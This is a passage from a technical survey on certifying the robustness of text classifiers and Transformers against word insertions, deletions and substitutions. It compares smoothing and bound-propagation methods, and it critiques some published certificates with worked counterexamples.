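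The certificate limits how far embeddings may move, so it can't be converted into a number of arbitrary word edits. According to *CERT-ED*, *Text-CRS* covers a limited set of edits of one type at a time, and its certified edit distance is zero for any text longer than two words. Its certificates can still be useful for synonym substitutions, even though they don't cover replacing a word with any other word in the vocabulary.

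*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses padding, to certify LLaVA-Guard, a model that flags unsafe combinations of a picture and a prompt. The attacker may alter the picture slightly and append up to $d$ tokens to the prompt. The method pads every prompt to the same maximum length, so appending three tokens means replacing three padding tokens, and the certificate depends only on the number of tokens replaced.

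The device works well for suffixes because the original prompt stays in place, but an insertion in mid-sentence moves every later token. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens and the attacker inserts one after the fifth. The new token takes place 6, the old tokens 6 to 20 move to places 7 to 21, and the last of them replaces a padding token. Unless some neighbouring tokens are identical, 16 places hold a different token. A certificate based on the number of changed places must therefore allow for 16 changes, whereas under deletion smoothing the insertion is one edit.

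Delattre and colleagues certified far smaller budgets than this, averaging 3.07 tokens for suffixes and 0.33 when the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the prompt. Smoothing the whole prompt also lowers accuracy, because this method replaces words with random ones. Accuracy fell to 32% when it replaced a quarter of the tokens throughout the prompt, without any noise on the image, but was 95% when it replaced a quarter of the suffix tokens only.

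### A Lipschitz constant for edit distance

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. Suppose one edit can change the gap between the correct label's score and another label's score by at most $G$. If the gap is $g$, the correct label stays ahead for at least $\lfloor g/G \rfloor$ edits. With $g = 2.5$ and $G = 1$, the certified radius is 2. The proof is deterministic and takes one run of the model.

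Abad Rocamora and colleagues compute such a constant for convolutional classifiers that read text one character at a time, so the edits are insertions, deletions and substitutions of single characters. To measure distance inside the network, where the characters have become vectors, they use the ERP distance. It matches up two sequences as edit distance does, but replacing a vector $u$ with $v$ adds $\|u - v\|$ to the distance, and inserting or deleting $u$ adds $\|u\|$. Shifting later vectors to new positions adds nothing.

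They then bound how much each part of the network can increase this distance:

- For the embeddings, one edit costs at most the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater. Call this $M(E)$.
- A convolution slides a window of $q$ places along the sequence and multiplies the vector at each place in the window by a weight matrix $K_i$. The bound for this layer is $M(K) = \sum_{i=1}^{q} \|K_i\|$.
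- The classifier adds up the results over the whole text and applies a final weight vector for each label. The bound here is the size of the difference between the two labels' vectors.

Multiplying the bounds gives $G$. Abad Rocamora and colleagues hold the Lipschitz constant at 1 during training, so the certified radius equals the score gap, rounded down. On AG-News, they verified 38.80% of texts at a distance of one character and 13.93% at two. Verification was four to seven orders of magnitude faster than with earlier methods, some of which need tens of thousands of runs for a single text.

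However, the constant appears to be too small for insertions and deletions, as a network with one convolution shows. Its alphabet is A and B, with one-number embeddings $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The convolution has a window five characters wide and adds the embeddings of the first and last characters, ignoring the three between them. The network pads both ends of the text with zeros, applies ReLU to the convolution's outputs and sums the results. Since $M(E) = 1$, $M(K) = 2$ and the final weight is 1, one edit should change the score by at most 2.

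The text ABABBABA has a score of 2. Inserting an A in the middle gives ABABABABA, which has a score of 5. In the original text, every complete window begins and ends with different letters, so their values cancel. After the insertion, every complete window begins and ends with the same letter. The change of 3 exceeds the published bound, which accounts for the new character but not for the new pairing of old characters on either side of it. Similar examples with wider windows exceed the bound by more.

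Substitutions don't cause this problem, because they leave all other characters in place. Trained networks may also behave better than this one, so it is unclear whether any of the reported certificates are wrong. But the verified accuracies at distances one and two need a corrected constant before they count as proofs against insertions and deletions.

The method covers only convolutional classifiers, though Abad Rocamora and colleagues believe it can extend to more complex models. A Transformer with added position vectors would pose a difficulty, because shifting a word would change its embedding. With the 512-coordinate sinusoidal encodings considered earlier, an insertion that shifts 100 later words would move their position vectors by a total of about 23 times the length of one vector. The bound for the embedding layer would therefore grow with the length of the text.

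### The costs of a vote

The chance of being wrong is the most obvious weakness of a statistical certificate and the easiest to reduce. *CERT-ED* and *AdaptDel* estimate $\mu$ from a sample, so their certificates can be wrong, and both allow a 5% error probability for each text. For example, if all 4,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on $\mu$ is 99.93% at an error probability of 5% and 99.83% at 0.1%. With 90% of words deleted, the certified radius is 6 in both cases.

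The certificate applies to an ideal vote over all possible copies, but a user sees only a vote over a sample. In the earlier example, three edits could leave the correct label with 52.9% of the ideal vote. A sample of 1,000 copies would then produce the wrong label about 3% of the time, even though the certificate is valid.

Smoothing also requires a lot of computation for every prediction. *CERT-ED* runs RoBERTa 1,000 times to label a text and 4,000 more times to certify it. At a deletion rate of 90%, the copies are short enough that the 5,000 runs process about as many words as 500 runs on the full text. Larger models need considerably more computation. Delattre and colleagues use 10,000 samples per input, and computing their full set of joint text and image certificates takes about 500 seconds on an H100, a high-end graphics card.

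More computation can't help with edits that change a text's meaning. In an example from *RS-Del*, "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" are one substitution apart, so a sentiment classifier that is right about both must have a certified radius of 0 at each. A radius of six arbitrary word edits may be reasonable for a 228-word spam email, whose purpose is clear throughout, but the appropriate radius for a one-line film review is often 0. *AdaptDel* acknowledges that edit distance is only a proxy for whether meaning is preserved.

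Deletion smoothing can also certify the narrower spaces that ARC and ARC-Tran use, since its bound applies to any pair of texts. For up to two duplicated words and two synonyms, the worst case has $a = 2$ and $b = 4$, and the correct label is safe if

$$p^2\left(\mu - 1 + p^2\right) > \tfrac12.$$

When the method deletes 90% of words, this requires 81% of the vote, which is realistic for a long review. If it deletes 84% of words or fewer, even a unanimous vote fails the condition. Deleting more than that would shrink a 20-word sentence, about the length Zhang and colleagues used to test their verifiers, to three words.

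## Verified robustness of Transformers and recurrent networks compared

Zhang and colleagues tested both of their interval verifiers, ARC for LSTMs and ARC-Tran for Transformers, on SST2 with up to two words duplicated and two replaced by synonyms.

The Transformer has one layer of causal attention with two heads. Two feed-forward layers then compute the label from the output at the last token. Zhang and colleagues left out layer normalisation, a step in conventional Transformer layers that rescales each token's vector. In a preprint of 27 May 2024, they describe the implementation as a prototype and the results as preliminary.

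They trained the Transformer in the same four ways as the LSTMs. The table gives percentages of the test set. The recurrent networks' scores come from the paper in which Zhang and colleagues introduced ARC. Bi-LSTM stands for bidirectional LSTM.

| Model | Training | Plain | Exhaustive | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Ordinary | 79.90 | 63.32 | 9.06 |
| | Random edits | 80.51 | 67.33 | 8.95 |
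| | HotFlip edits | 79.79 | 71.22 | 14.22 |
| | Certified | 79.19 | 72.71 | 64.80 |
| LSTM | Ordinary | 84.6 | 55.1 | 0.5 |
| | Random edits | 84.7 | 61.5 | 0.3 |
| | HotFlip edits | 82.5 | 62.0 | 0.0 |
| | Certified | 80.2 | 64.0 | 55.4 |
| Bi-LSTM | Ordinary | 83.0 | 56.1 | 2.1 |
| | Random edits | 83.5 | 59.1 | 1.3 |
| | HotFlip edits | 82.8 | 55.5 | 0.1 |
| | Certified | 80.2 | 66.4 | 59.8 |

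After certified training, the Transformer has the highest certified accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Transformers may be more robust than LSTMs or easier to verify. Exhaustive accuracy tests the first explanation, and the gap between exhaustive and certified accuracy tests the second.

### The lead in exhaustive accuracy

With certified training, the Transformer's exhaustive accuracy is 8.7 points higher than the LSTM's and 6.3 points higher than the Bi-LSTM's. With ordinary training, it already leads the LSTM by 8.2 points and the Bi-LSTM by 7.2, so certified training didn't create the advantage. Certified training raises exhaustive accuracy by similar amounts in all three networks, between 8.9 and 10.3 points.

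The lead is too large to be explained by the choice of test sentences. SST2 has 1,821 of them, so that choice would rarely shift the difference by more than about three points. But a better-trained LSTM would narrow the lead. Zhang and colleagues also trained an LSTM with bounds for the duplications only, and listed the synonym substitutions individually. That model reached 66.7% exhaustive accuracy and 82.6% plain accuracy. The certified Transformer is six points ahead of it in exhaustive accuracy and three points behind in plain accuracy.

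The Transformer is less accurate on unedited text, and a model that responds weakly to individual words might be both less accurate and harder to fool. Low plain accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness, though. A convolutional network that Zhang and colleagues trained with A3T, their earlier method for making models robust, had the same plain accuracy as the ordinary Transformer, 79.9%, but its exhaustive accuracy was only 57.7%.

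Another possible explanation is that attention takes an average. Suppose a word has attention weight $a$ and value $v$, and the average over the whole text is $f$. If an attacker doubles the word, and we ignore the shift in positions, the new average is

$$\frac{f + a v}{1 + a} = f + \frac{a}{1 + a}\,(v - f).$$

Duplicating a word with an attention weight of 0.05 moves the output less than 5% of the way towards that word's value. An LSTM passes the second copy through its gates again, with no such limit on the effect. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because it combines duplications with synonym substitutions and doesn't report results for either alone.

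### The gap between exhaustive and certified accuracy

After certified training, ARC-Tran proves robustness for 89% of the sentences on which the Transformer is actually robust. ARC does so for 87% with the LSTM and 90% with the Bi-LSTM. The Transformer's certified accuracy is 9.4 points higher than the LSTM's, but 8.7 of those points come from its higher exhaustive accuracy. The gap between exhaustive and certified accuracy is smaller for the Bi-LSTM than for the Transformer. These figures give little support to the claim that Transformers are easier to verify.

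For models without certified training, ARC-Tran proves robustness for 13% to 20% of the sentences on which the Transformers are robust, while ARC does so for at most 1% with the LSTMs and 4% with the Bi-LSTMs. The repeated multiplications in an LSTM probably loosen ARC's bounds more than ARC-Tran's recurrence loosens its own.

Even so, ARC-Tran fails to certify at least four-fifths of the robust sentences when the model has had no certified training. The Transformer trained on HotFlip edits is nearly as robust as the one with certified training, with exhaustive accuracy only 1.5 points lower, but its certified accuracy is 50 points lower. The LSTMs show the same pattern.

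All the certified figures for the Transformer also depend on the verifier handling the last word's query soundly, and the paper doesn't explain how it handles that query. The exhaustive figures don't depend on this.

### Differences other than architecture

The two papers don't hold everything else equal. The LSTMs trained with ARC have a state size of 100. Zhang and colleagues tried six settings for the weight of the certified loss and trained for 24 epochs (passes through the data). The ARC-Tran paper doesn't report the Transformer's width, its word embeddings or any tuning, so the Transformer might be larger or smaller than the LSTMs, or start from better embeddings.

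Both papers report one score per model and do not show how scores vary across random seeds. Differences of one or two points, such as those between the three verification gaps, could therefore come from the random starting weights.

The comparison also covers only one dataset and one perturbation space, and the choice of edits can change the ranking. With duplications and synonyms, the certified Bi-LSTM scores 4.4 points above the certified LSTM. It scores 1.6 points below with deletions and synonyms, and 3.2 points below with deletions and duplications. A Transformer's rank relative to these recurrent networks may therefore also depend on the edits.

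Deletions are the most important omission. The ARC-Tran prototype handles only duplications and synonym substitutions, so its treatment of shifted positions has been tested only on texts that grow.

### Word substitution with small models of each kind

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, made a closer comparison, although only for substitutions. They built auto_LiRPA, a software library that automatically derives linear bounds for a network, and applied it to two SST2 classifiers, a one-layer Transformer with four heads and a one-layer Bi-LSTM. Both had a hidden size of 64 and read at most 32 tokens. The Transformer's layer normalisation omitted the division by the variance, which is hard to bound.

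The attacker may replace up to six words. For each word, Xu and colleagues took its eight nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors designed to separate synonyms from antonyms, and removed those that a language model found unlikely in the sentence. auto_LiRPA bounds the margin from below by a linear function of the word embeddings,

$$b + \sum_t W_t\, e(\hat{w}_t),$$

where $\hat{w}_t$ is the original word at position $t$ or one of its substitutes. To find the minimum with at most $\delta$ substitutions, let $g_{i,j}$ be the lowest value of the sum over the first $i$ words when exactly $j$ of them have changed. Then

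$$g_{i,j} = \min\Big(g_{i-1,j} + W_i\, e(w_i),\;\; g_{i-1,j-1} + \min_{w'} W_i\, e(w')\Big).$$

The first option keeps word $i$, and the second replaces it with its most damaging substitute. If the most damaging substitutes for four words would change the sum by $-0.5$, $-0.2$, $-0.1$ and $+0.3$, a budget of two substitutions lowers the bound by 0.7.

Zhang and colleagues call this a special case of ARC. Both methods count edits from left to right, but ARC bounds the LSTM's state after each word, while this recursion minimises a linear bound on the whole network's output. ARC covers more kinds of edit, but its bounds may be looser.

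The table gives plain accuracy and verified accuracy against six substitutions, in percent. For ordinary training, the verified accuracy comes from the best of the three verifiers. The middle two rows are averages over five random seeds.

| Training | LSTM plain | LSTM verified | Transformer plain | Transformer verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9 | 0.6 | 82.0 | 38.7 |
| Intervals, budget 6 | 79.8 | 76.2 | 78.4 | 76.6 |
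| Linear bounds, then intervals, budget 6 | 79.4 | 76.6 | 78.5 | 77.4 |
| Linear bounds, then intervals, budget 1 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 78.5 | 77.1 |

After certified training, neither model has clearly higher verified accuracy. In the third row, the Transformer leads by 0.8 points on average, but the LSTM's score has a standard deviation of 1.4 points across seeds, compared with 0.2 for the Transformer. In the last row, the LSTM leads by 1.5 points. The budgets in these rows matter less than they seem to, because the final epochs use only interval bounds, which ignore the budget and train both models against any number of substitutions.

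These figures also limit how far the two models can differ in robustness. Xu and colleagues don't report exhaustive accuracy, but it must lie between verified and plain accuracy. In the third row, that puts it between 77.4% and 78.5% for the Transformer and between 76.6% and 79.4% for the LSTM. On average, the Transformer can be at most 1.9 points more robust and may be up to 2 points less robust, which rules out an eight-point lead like the one in the ARC-Tran experiment. One possible reason for the difference between the experiments is that this test has no duplications, which averaging may withstand better than recurrence.

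With ordinary training, the tightest linear bounds verified 65.0% of sentences for the Transformer against one substitution and 38.7% against six, but none for the LSTM. Plain intervals verified only 0.6% for either model. The linear-bound results agree with the ARC-Tran result that an ordinary Transformer is easier to verify.

However, the LSTM's score of zero may exaggerate the difference. In Zhang and colleagues' small test, which used different synonyms, POPQORN's linear bounds certified some sentences on an ordinary LSTM.

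*STR-Cert* (2024) found a similar pattern in networks that read words from photographs. As the allowed change to the image grew, the share of images certified as robust fell faster for two models with LSTM layers than for a vision Transformer. *STR-Cert* attributes this to the multiplications inside each LSTM cell. The certified share also dropped sharply for words longer than nine characters, especially in the model with two LSTM layers. Certifying an image took an average of 49 seconds with one LSTM layer, 92 seconds with two and 14 seconds for the Transformer.

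The evidence for easier verification therefore applies mainly to models that haven't had certified training. After training adapts the network to the verifier, the advantage nearly disappears in both SST2 experiments.

### BERT and an LSTM under random smoothing

Zhang and colleagues support their reading by citing *Text-CRS*, the smoothing method that certifies robustness against four kinds of word edit. Its experiments compare BERT, a 12-layer pretrained Transformer, with a one-layer Bi-LSTM on news topics, Amazon reviews and IMDB reviews.

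The table shows results averaged over the three datasets. The certified columns use the best of three noise levels for each dataset. The last two columns give the share of attacks that failed against the models without smoothing.

| Edit | LSTM certified | BERT certified | Attacks failed, LSTM | Attacks failed, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | 85.5% | 92.0% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Reordering | 89.9% | 94.3% | 56.9% | 20.7% |
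| Insertion | 85.3% | 92.9% | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Deletion | 88.7% | 93.3% | 34.1% | 44.8% |

BERT has higher certified accuracy for every edit, but it is also more accurate without smoothing, at 93.2% compared with 89.3%. This 3.9-point difference accounts for most of its lead on reordering (4.4 points) and deletion (4.6 points), where both models had the same noise levels. The certified percentages appear to count a text however small its certificate is, so they mostly measure accuracy on noisy text.

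BERT leads by 6.5 points for substitution, which suggests some benefit beyond plain accuracy. Its lead is larger for insertion, at 7.6 points, but the insertion certificates aren't comparable. They limit distances between word embeddings, the two models use different embeddings, and BERT received noise five times as strong.

This experiment also reveals little about position encodings, because the noise for insertion and deletion shuffles the whole text, so the models learn to classify it without word order. The LSTM tolerated reordering almost as well as BERT, although *Text-CRS* suggests that BERT tolerates it because attention combines information from every word. Training on fully shuffled text lowered the LSTM's plain accuracy by at most 1.5 points, and by only 0.1 on IMDB.

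Without smoothing, BERT was much more vulnerable to reordering than the LSTM. On Amazon reviews, BERT withstood 5% of reordering attacks, compared with 54% for the LSTM. However, BERT withstood synonym and deletion attacks better than the LSTM did. Which model is more robust therefore depends on the type of edit, even when one is larger and pretrained.

### Architecture and pretraining

BERT has 12 layers and was pretrained on a large body of text. The LSTM in *Text-CRS* has one layer, and only its word vectors were pretrained. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of attention from the effects of pretraining and size.

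In *Double Perturbation* (2021), an LSTM with pretrained word vectors reached 81.7% plain accuracy, a three-layer Transformer without BERT's pretraining reached 82.1%, and BERT reached 92.7%. Switching from the LSTM to the small Transformer therefore gained 0.4 points, and switching from the small Transformer to BERT gained 10.6. Higher plain accuracy also raises the upper limit on certified accuracy.

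The same problem affects *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022), which certified BERT and a Bi-LSTM on samples of 200 texts. On IMDB, BERT was robust to every three-word substitution on 61.5% of the texts, a larger share than for the Bi-LSTM. On SNLI, whose texts are much shorter, BERT was robust to every four-word substitution on only 6.4%.

To isolate the effect of attention, researchers would need to certify either a BERT-sized Transformer without pretraining or an LSTM pretrained on the same text as BERT.

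## Obstacles to certifying deeper and larger models

ARC-Tran's published test used a Transformer with one layer and no layer normalisation. BERT has 12 layers, applies layer normalisation in each, and takes pieces of words as input instead of whole words.

### A second layer needs every first-layer output

ARC-Tran needs only one pass for a one-layer classifier that reads the last token. A second layer computes its keys and values from the first layer's outputs at every word, so ARC-Tran must run a separate pass with each word's query.

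For example, let the words of "to the movie" have values 6, 0 and 2 and keys $0$, $\ln 2$ and $\ln 3$, as in the earlier numerical check. Let their queries be 1, 2 and 1. We ignore positions.

| Word | Query | Exponentials of the scores | First-layer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| to | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| the | 2 | 1, 4 | 1.2 |
| movie | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |

In the pass for "movie", the running average after "to the" is 2 and the total is 3. The second layer needs the output for "the", which is 1.2. The verifier can't compute this from 2 and 3, so it has to start again with the query of "the". Three words therefore take six steps in the first layer and three more in the second.

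Edits make this take much more computation. For a text of twenty words, with up to two duplications and two synonym substitutions, ARC needs at most 720 steps when one pass is enough. If each of its 180 sets of edited prefixes needs its own pass, the first layer takes up to 68,000 steps. The perturbation space has only 36,711 strings, so on a text this short it would be simpler to run the model on all of them. ARC would regain its advantage on longer texts, because going from 20 to 200 words multiplies the number of steps by about a hundred and the number of strings by about ten thousand.

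The bounds also become looser with depth. Suppose the attacker deletes "to" or "the", all queries are 1, and the second layer gives equal weight to the two remaining words. The first-layer outputs are 0 and 1.2 for "the movie" and 6 and 3 for "to movie", so the second layer's output is 0.6 or 4.5. The verifier has the interval $[0, 6]$ for the first word's output and $[1.2, 3.6]$ for that of "movie", which gives $[0.6, 4.8]$. The upper end is too high because the first layer's bound for "movie" is 3.6, while the true maximum is 3. In longer texts, the second layer also adds errors when the verifier pairs the running state from one edit with a first-layer output from another.

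The final query is also harder to handle in a deeper model. In a one-layer model it can take only a few values, six in the earlier example, so the verifier can run once for each. The second layer's query comes from the last word's first-layer output, which may be different for every edited string. A fixed marker at the start of an encoder's input doesn't solve this, because the marker's first-layer output depends on all the words.

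Verifiers for fixed-length edits already handle several layers, although their bounds loosen with depth. They could be used here by listing only the edits that change the length. A 20-word text has 211 ways to duplicate at most two words, and for each one a fixed-length verifier could bound the effect of synonym substitutions with every word in its correct position. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the linear-relaxation verifier from 2020 took 11.38 seconds per task on a six-layer SST model. At that rate, 211 tasks would take about 40 minutes.

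### Dividing by an uncertain standard deviation

With $\mu$ as the mean of the $d$ coordinates of a token's vector, layer normalisation computes

$$f(x)_i = w_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma} + b_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i - \mu)^2 + \epsilon_s},$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned and $\epsilon_s$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

A good lower bound on $\sigma$ is hard to find. If $x_i - \mu$ can be positive or negative, the linear lower bound on its square is 0. When this happens for many coordinates, the lower bound on $\sigma$ falls close to $\sqrt{\epsilon_s}$, and dividing by such a small number gives very large upper bounds.

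Suppose a vector has 256 coordinates, each 1 above or 1 below the mean, so that $\sigma$ is about 1. A change of length 1.1 can push any one coordinate past the mean, but not all of them at once, and $\sigma$ stays above 0.93. A verifier that bounds each square separately must allow for all the squares being 0 at once. If $\epsilon_s$ is 0.0001, its lower bound on $\sigma$ is 0.01, so it must allow for the layer magnifying the vector a hundredfold. The verifier could tighten its bound on the output, since no coordinate of a normalised 256-coordinate vector can exceed 16, but the largest value any coordinate can reach here is about 2.1.

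Shi and colleagues removed the division and kept only $w_i(x_i - \mu) + b_i$. The table shows how this affected plain accuracy and the average certified radius in the $\ell_2$ norm, with the radius given as a share of the distance to the nearest label-changing word.

| Dataset and layers | Accuracy with division | Accuracy without | Certified share with division | Certified share without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
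| Yelp, 1 | 91.7% | 91.5% | 0.13% | 48% |
| Yelp, 2 | 92.0% | 91.5% | 0.016% | 14% |
| SST, 1 | 83.0% | 83.2% | 0.082% | 69% |
| SST, 2 | 82.5% | 83.5% | 0.017% | 50% |

These shares give a fairer comparison than the raw radii, because the nearest label-changing word is about 15 units away in the models with division and about 1 unit away in the others. The standard model normalises the embeddings immediately, so training can probably give them any scale without changing the input to later layers.

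In later work, Xu and colleagues also removed the division from the normalisation step, while Zhang and colleagues left out the whole step and list a bounding rule for it as future work. Changing the architecture is reasonable for a small classifier that researchers train themselves, since it barely reduces accuracy. But it doesn't help to certify a released model such as BERT, because removing the division from a trained network changes its output.

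### One character can change the number of tokens

Large models don't have an embedding for every word, so a tokeniser splits rare words into pieces, each with its own embedding and position. BERT's tokeniser for lower-case English works through a word from left to right, taking the longest piece in its vocabulary each time. It splits "embedding" into three pieces, "em", "bed" and "ding", and "embeddings" into four, with "s" as the last. Replacing "embedding" with "embeddings" therefore substitutes one word for another but inserts a token into the model's input. A typing error can also add a token, as when "movie", which is one token, is mistyped as "moviee" and split into "movie" and "e".

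A fixed-length verifier can't certify a synonym substitution that adds a token, even though it was built for synonym substitutions. ARC-Tran's method of adding positions after the edit would work if its rules described tokens instead of words. Its fixed-length rules would then have to separate replacements that keep the same number of tokens from those that add a token.

Giving each of those rules its own budget would allow too many edits in total. The verifier could count edits under both rules against one budget, but the number of edits would then no longer determine how far the later tokens have moved. If up to two substitutions can each add zero or one token, the verifier must track six combinations of edits and shifts instead of three edit counts. Deletion smoothing avoids the problem when it deletes whole words before the tokeniser runs.

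### Sequential passes and zonotopes

Ordinary attention computes all its scores with matrix multiplication, which graphics cards do in parallel. In ARC-Tran's recurrence, each step has to wait for the previous one, and Zhang and colleagues list the resulting slowdown as a limitation. A text of 1,000 tokens requires 1,000 steps in sequence, even if processors are idle. Combining steps in parallel is also difficult because the verifier joins different edits between steps.

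The slowdown affects verification and certified training, but it need not affect the deployed classifier, which can use ordinary attention because the recurrence gives the same output. Training is the greater concern because it recomputes the bounds for every text in every pass through the data.

Zhang and colleagues propose tightening the bounds by replacing intervals with zonotopes, which can represent the constraint that the weights of the new word and the old average sum to 1. If the new word's weight is $0.5 + 0.1\varepsilon_1$, with $\varepsilon_1$ between $-1$ and 1, the old average's weight is $0.5 - 0.1\varepsilon_1$, and $\varepsilon_1$ cancels in the sum.

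The earlier example had a previous average in $[2, 3]$, a new value in $[0, 1]$ and a weight in $[0.4, 0.6]$. Writing the previous average as $2.5 + 0.5\varepsilon_2$ and the new value as $0.5 + 0.5\varepsilon_3$ gives a new average of

$$1.5 - 0.2\varepsilon_1 + 0.25\varepsilon_2 + 0.25\varepsilon_3 + 0.05\varepsilon_1(\varepsilon_3 - \varepsilon_2).$$

The last term is at most 0.1 in size, so the result lies in $[0.7, 2.3]$. ARC-Tran's interval rule gives $[0.4, 2.6]$, and the true range is $[0.8, 2.2]$.

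An interval rule can reach the true range in this single step, as shown earlier, so the main benefit of zonotopes would come over many steps. The average and the total could share symbols, which would stop the verifier from combining the value of one edit with the score of another. However, ARC joins the results of different edits at nearly every word, and two zonotopes have no unique smallest zonotope that contains both. A poorly designed join would discard the shared symbols and lose this benefit. Each multiplication also adds a new symbol, so the description grows as the verifier moves through the text. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the proposal.

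### When the text can have any length

These obstacles concern particular verifiers. A broader question in complexity theory is whether any algorithm could always give the right answer. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies a basic version of this question, which is whether a given encoder that accepts or rejects texts accepts at least one. Many verification tasks contain this problem. For instance, proving that a filter never accepts a text with some forbidden pattern means proving that no possible text both contains the pattern and is accepted.

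They show that no algorithm can solve it for every encoder in a certain class, by building encoders that check solutions to a tiling puzzle. The puzzle gives a finite set of tiles, rules about which tiles may be neighbours, and a first and last tile. It asks whether the tiles can fill a triangle of any size. No algorithm can answer this for every set of tiles. A text can list the tiles row by row, and a four-layer encoder can check it:

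1. The first two layers use the position encoding to work out each tile's row and column.
2. The third layer compares each tile with its neighbours.
3. The fourth layer accepts the text if every comparison succeeded.

The encoder accepts some text exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so an algorithm for the encoder would also solve the puzzle.

The proof needs a strong position encoding, which gives each token both its position $i$ and the sum $1 + 2 + \cdots + i$. It also needs hard attention, which uses only the tokens with the highest score. The result holds even if the number of bits of precision grows only logarithmically with the text's length. Sälzer and colleagues left open whether the result also holds for softmax attention.

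Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) show in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that the unbounded problem is undecidable even for a simpler model, with two softmax layers and no position encodings or causal masking. Such a model can't use word order, but it can test polynomial equations in the number of times each word occurs. No algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers, which is the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem. Removing position encodings therefore makes some edits easier to certify but doesn't make the unbounded problem solvable.

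The problem becomes decidable when each number has a fixed number of bits, as is usual on computers. With $b$ bits there are only $2^b$ different numbers, so a position encoding must eventually repeat or stop changing. Sälzer and colleagues prove that if a fixed-precision encoder with a repeating position encoding accepts any text, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size. They do this by cutting out unnecessary stretches whose length is a multiple of the encoding's period, so the remaining tokens keep the same encodings.

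The table summarises the results. NEXPTIME contains problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and EXPSPACE contains problems it can solve with exponential memory.

| Attention | Position information | Precision | Is some text accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | strong encoding | exact, or growing with the logarithm of length | undecidable |
| Softmax, two layers | none | exact | undecidable |
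| Hard or softmax | repeating encoding | fixed | in NEXPTIME |
| Hard or softmax | any encoding | fixed | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Hard, one token at a time | masking only | fixed | EXPSPACE-complete |

The last row comes from *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025). In the paper's model, each token attends to exactly one other token, and masks can restrict it to earlier or later ones. Such a network can implement a counter so large that the shortest text it accepts has at least $2^{2^n}$ tokens, although the network's size grows only as a power of $n$. For $n = 10$, that is about $10^{308}$ tokens. An RNN whose state holds $D$ numbers of $k$ bits each has at most $2^{kD}$ states, so if it accepts any text, it accepts one of at most $2^{kD}$ tokens. In this formal sense, Transformers can be harder to verify than RNNs of similar size. Deciding whether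 two Transformers of this kind accept the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete.

These are worst-case results for complete methods, and Sälzer and colleagues point out that the results don't rule out incomplete verifiers. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of Transformers that can't hold such large counters, which might be easier to verify.

Budgets remove the undecidability because they limit the length of the edited texts, so $S(x)$ is finite and a computer could in principle check every string in it. With constant budgets, the number of strings grows only as a power of the text's length, but it grows exponentially if the budgets increase in proportion to that length.

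Limiting only the length leaves far more to check. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about $10^{94}$ texts of twenty words. For the encoders in the table's first row, Sälzer and colleagues prove that the length-limited problem is NP-complete if the limit is about as large as the rest of the problem's description. It is NEXPTIME-complete if the limit is written in binary, because a few digits can then specify a very long text.

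### Certificates for a large language model

Researchers can't propagate bounds through a commercial model whose weights are secret, but they can send it altered texts and count its answers. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, do this with ChatGPT-3.5. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance and keeps a fixed number of them.
2. The method masks a random selection of these words and fills the gaps with similar words, mainly from the dictionary WordNet. It makes 1,000 such copies.
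3. It groups the copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group.
4. The model labels the remaining copies, and the size of the majority determines how many substituted words the certificate covers.

They tested 2,000 inputs each from SST-2, AG News and GSM8K, a set of math word problems whose label is the final number. The table gives the average certified radius in words. SelfDenoise, an earlier method, uses a language model to fill the gaps. Every method in the table starts from the shortened input.

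| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT was about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise because it doesn't need a language model to fill in masked words. In a separate test on Vicuna, an open model, the TextBugger attack succeeded on 41.3% of SST-2 inputs with CluCERT and 44.6% with SelfDenoise.

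The certificates cover only word substitutions, counted on the shortened input. They don't cover insertions or deletions. The proof also doesn't account for the possibility that an edit to the full text could change which words the first step keeps.

There are more serious problems with the proof. If the shortened input has $n$ words, the method leaves $s$ of them unmasked and the attacker changes $d$, the chance that at least one changed word stays visible is

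$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}.$$

With two labels, Wang and colleagues certify the input if $p - \gamma\Delta > \tfrac12$, where $p$ is the correct label's share of the vote. The factor $\gamma$ is the largest possible chance that the prediction changes when an altered word is visible. They can't measure $\gamma$, so they replace it with $p$, assuming that the model is equally likely to be correct on a copy whether or not that word is visible.

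This assumption fails for the words an attacker would choose. Suppose the method keeps 7 of 20 words, so each word is visible in 35% of copies. Suppose also that the model is right on every copy that shows a particular word, and on enough of the others to give $p = 0.8$. The formula gives $0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.35 = 0.52$, so the method certifies the input against one substitution. But if changing that word makes the model wrong whenever the word is visible, the correct label's share falls to 0.45 and the prediction changes. Using $\gamma = 1$ would have prevented this false certificate.

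The proof also assumes that two texts produce identical copies whenever the method masks every word where they differ. This is true for a plain mask, but if the method replaces the hidden word with a synonym, an attacker who changes the hidden word also changes the synonym. The reported radii are therefore better read as estimates of robustness than as certificates, even statistical ones.

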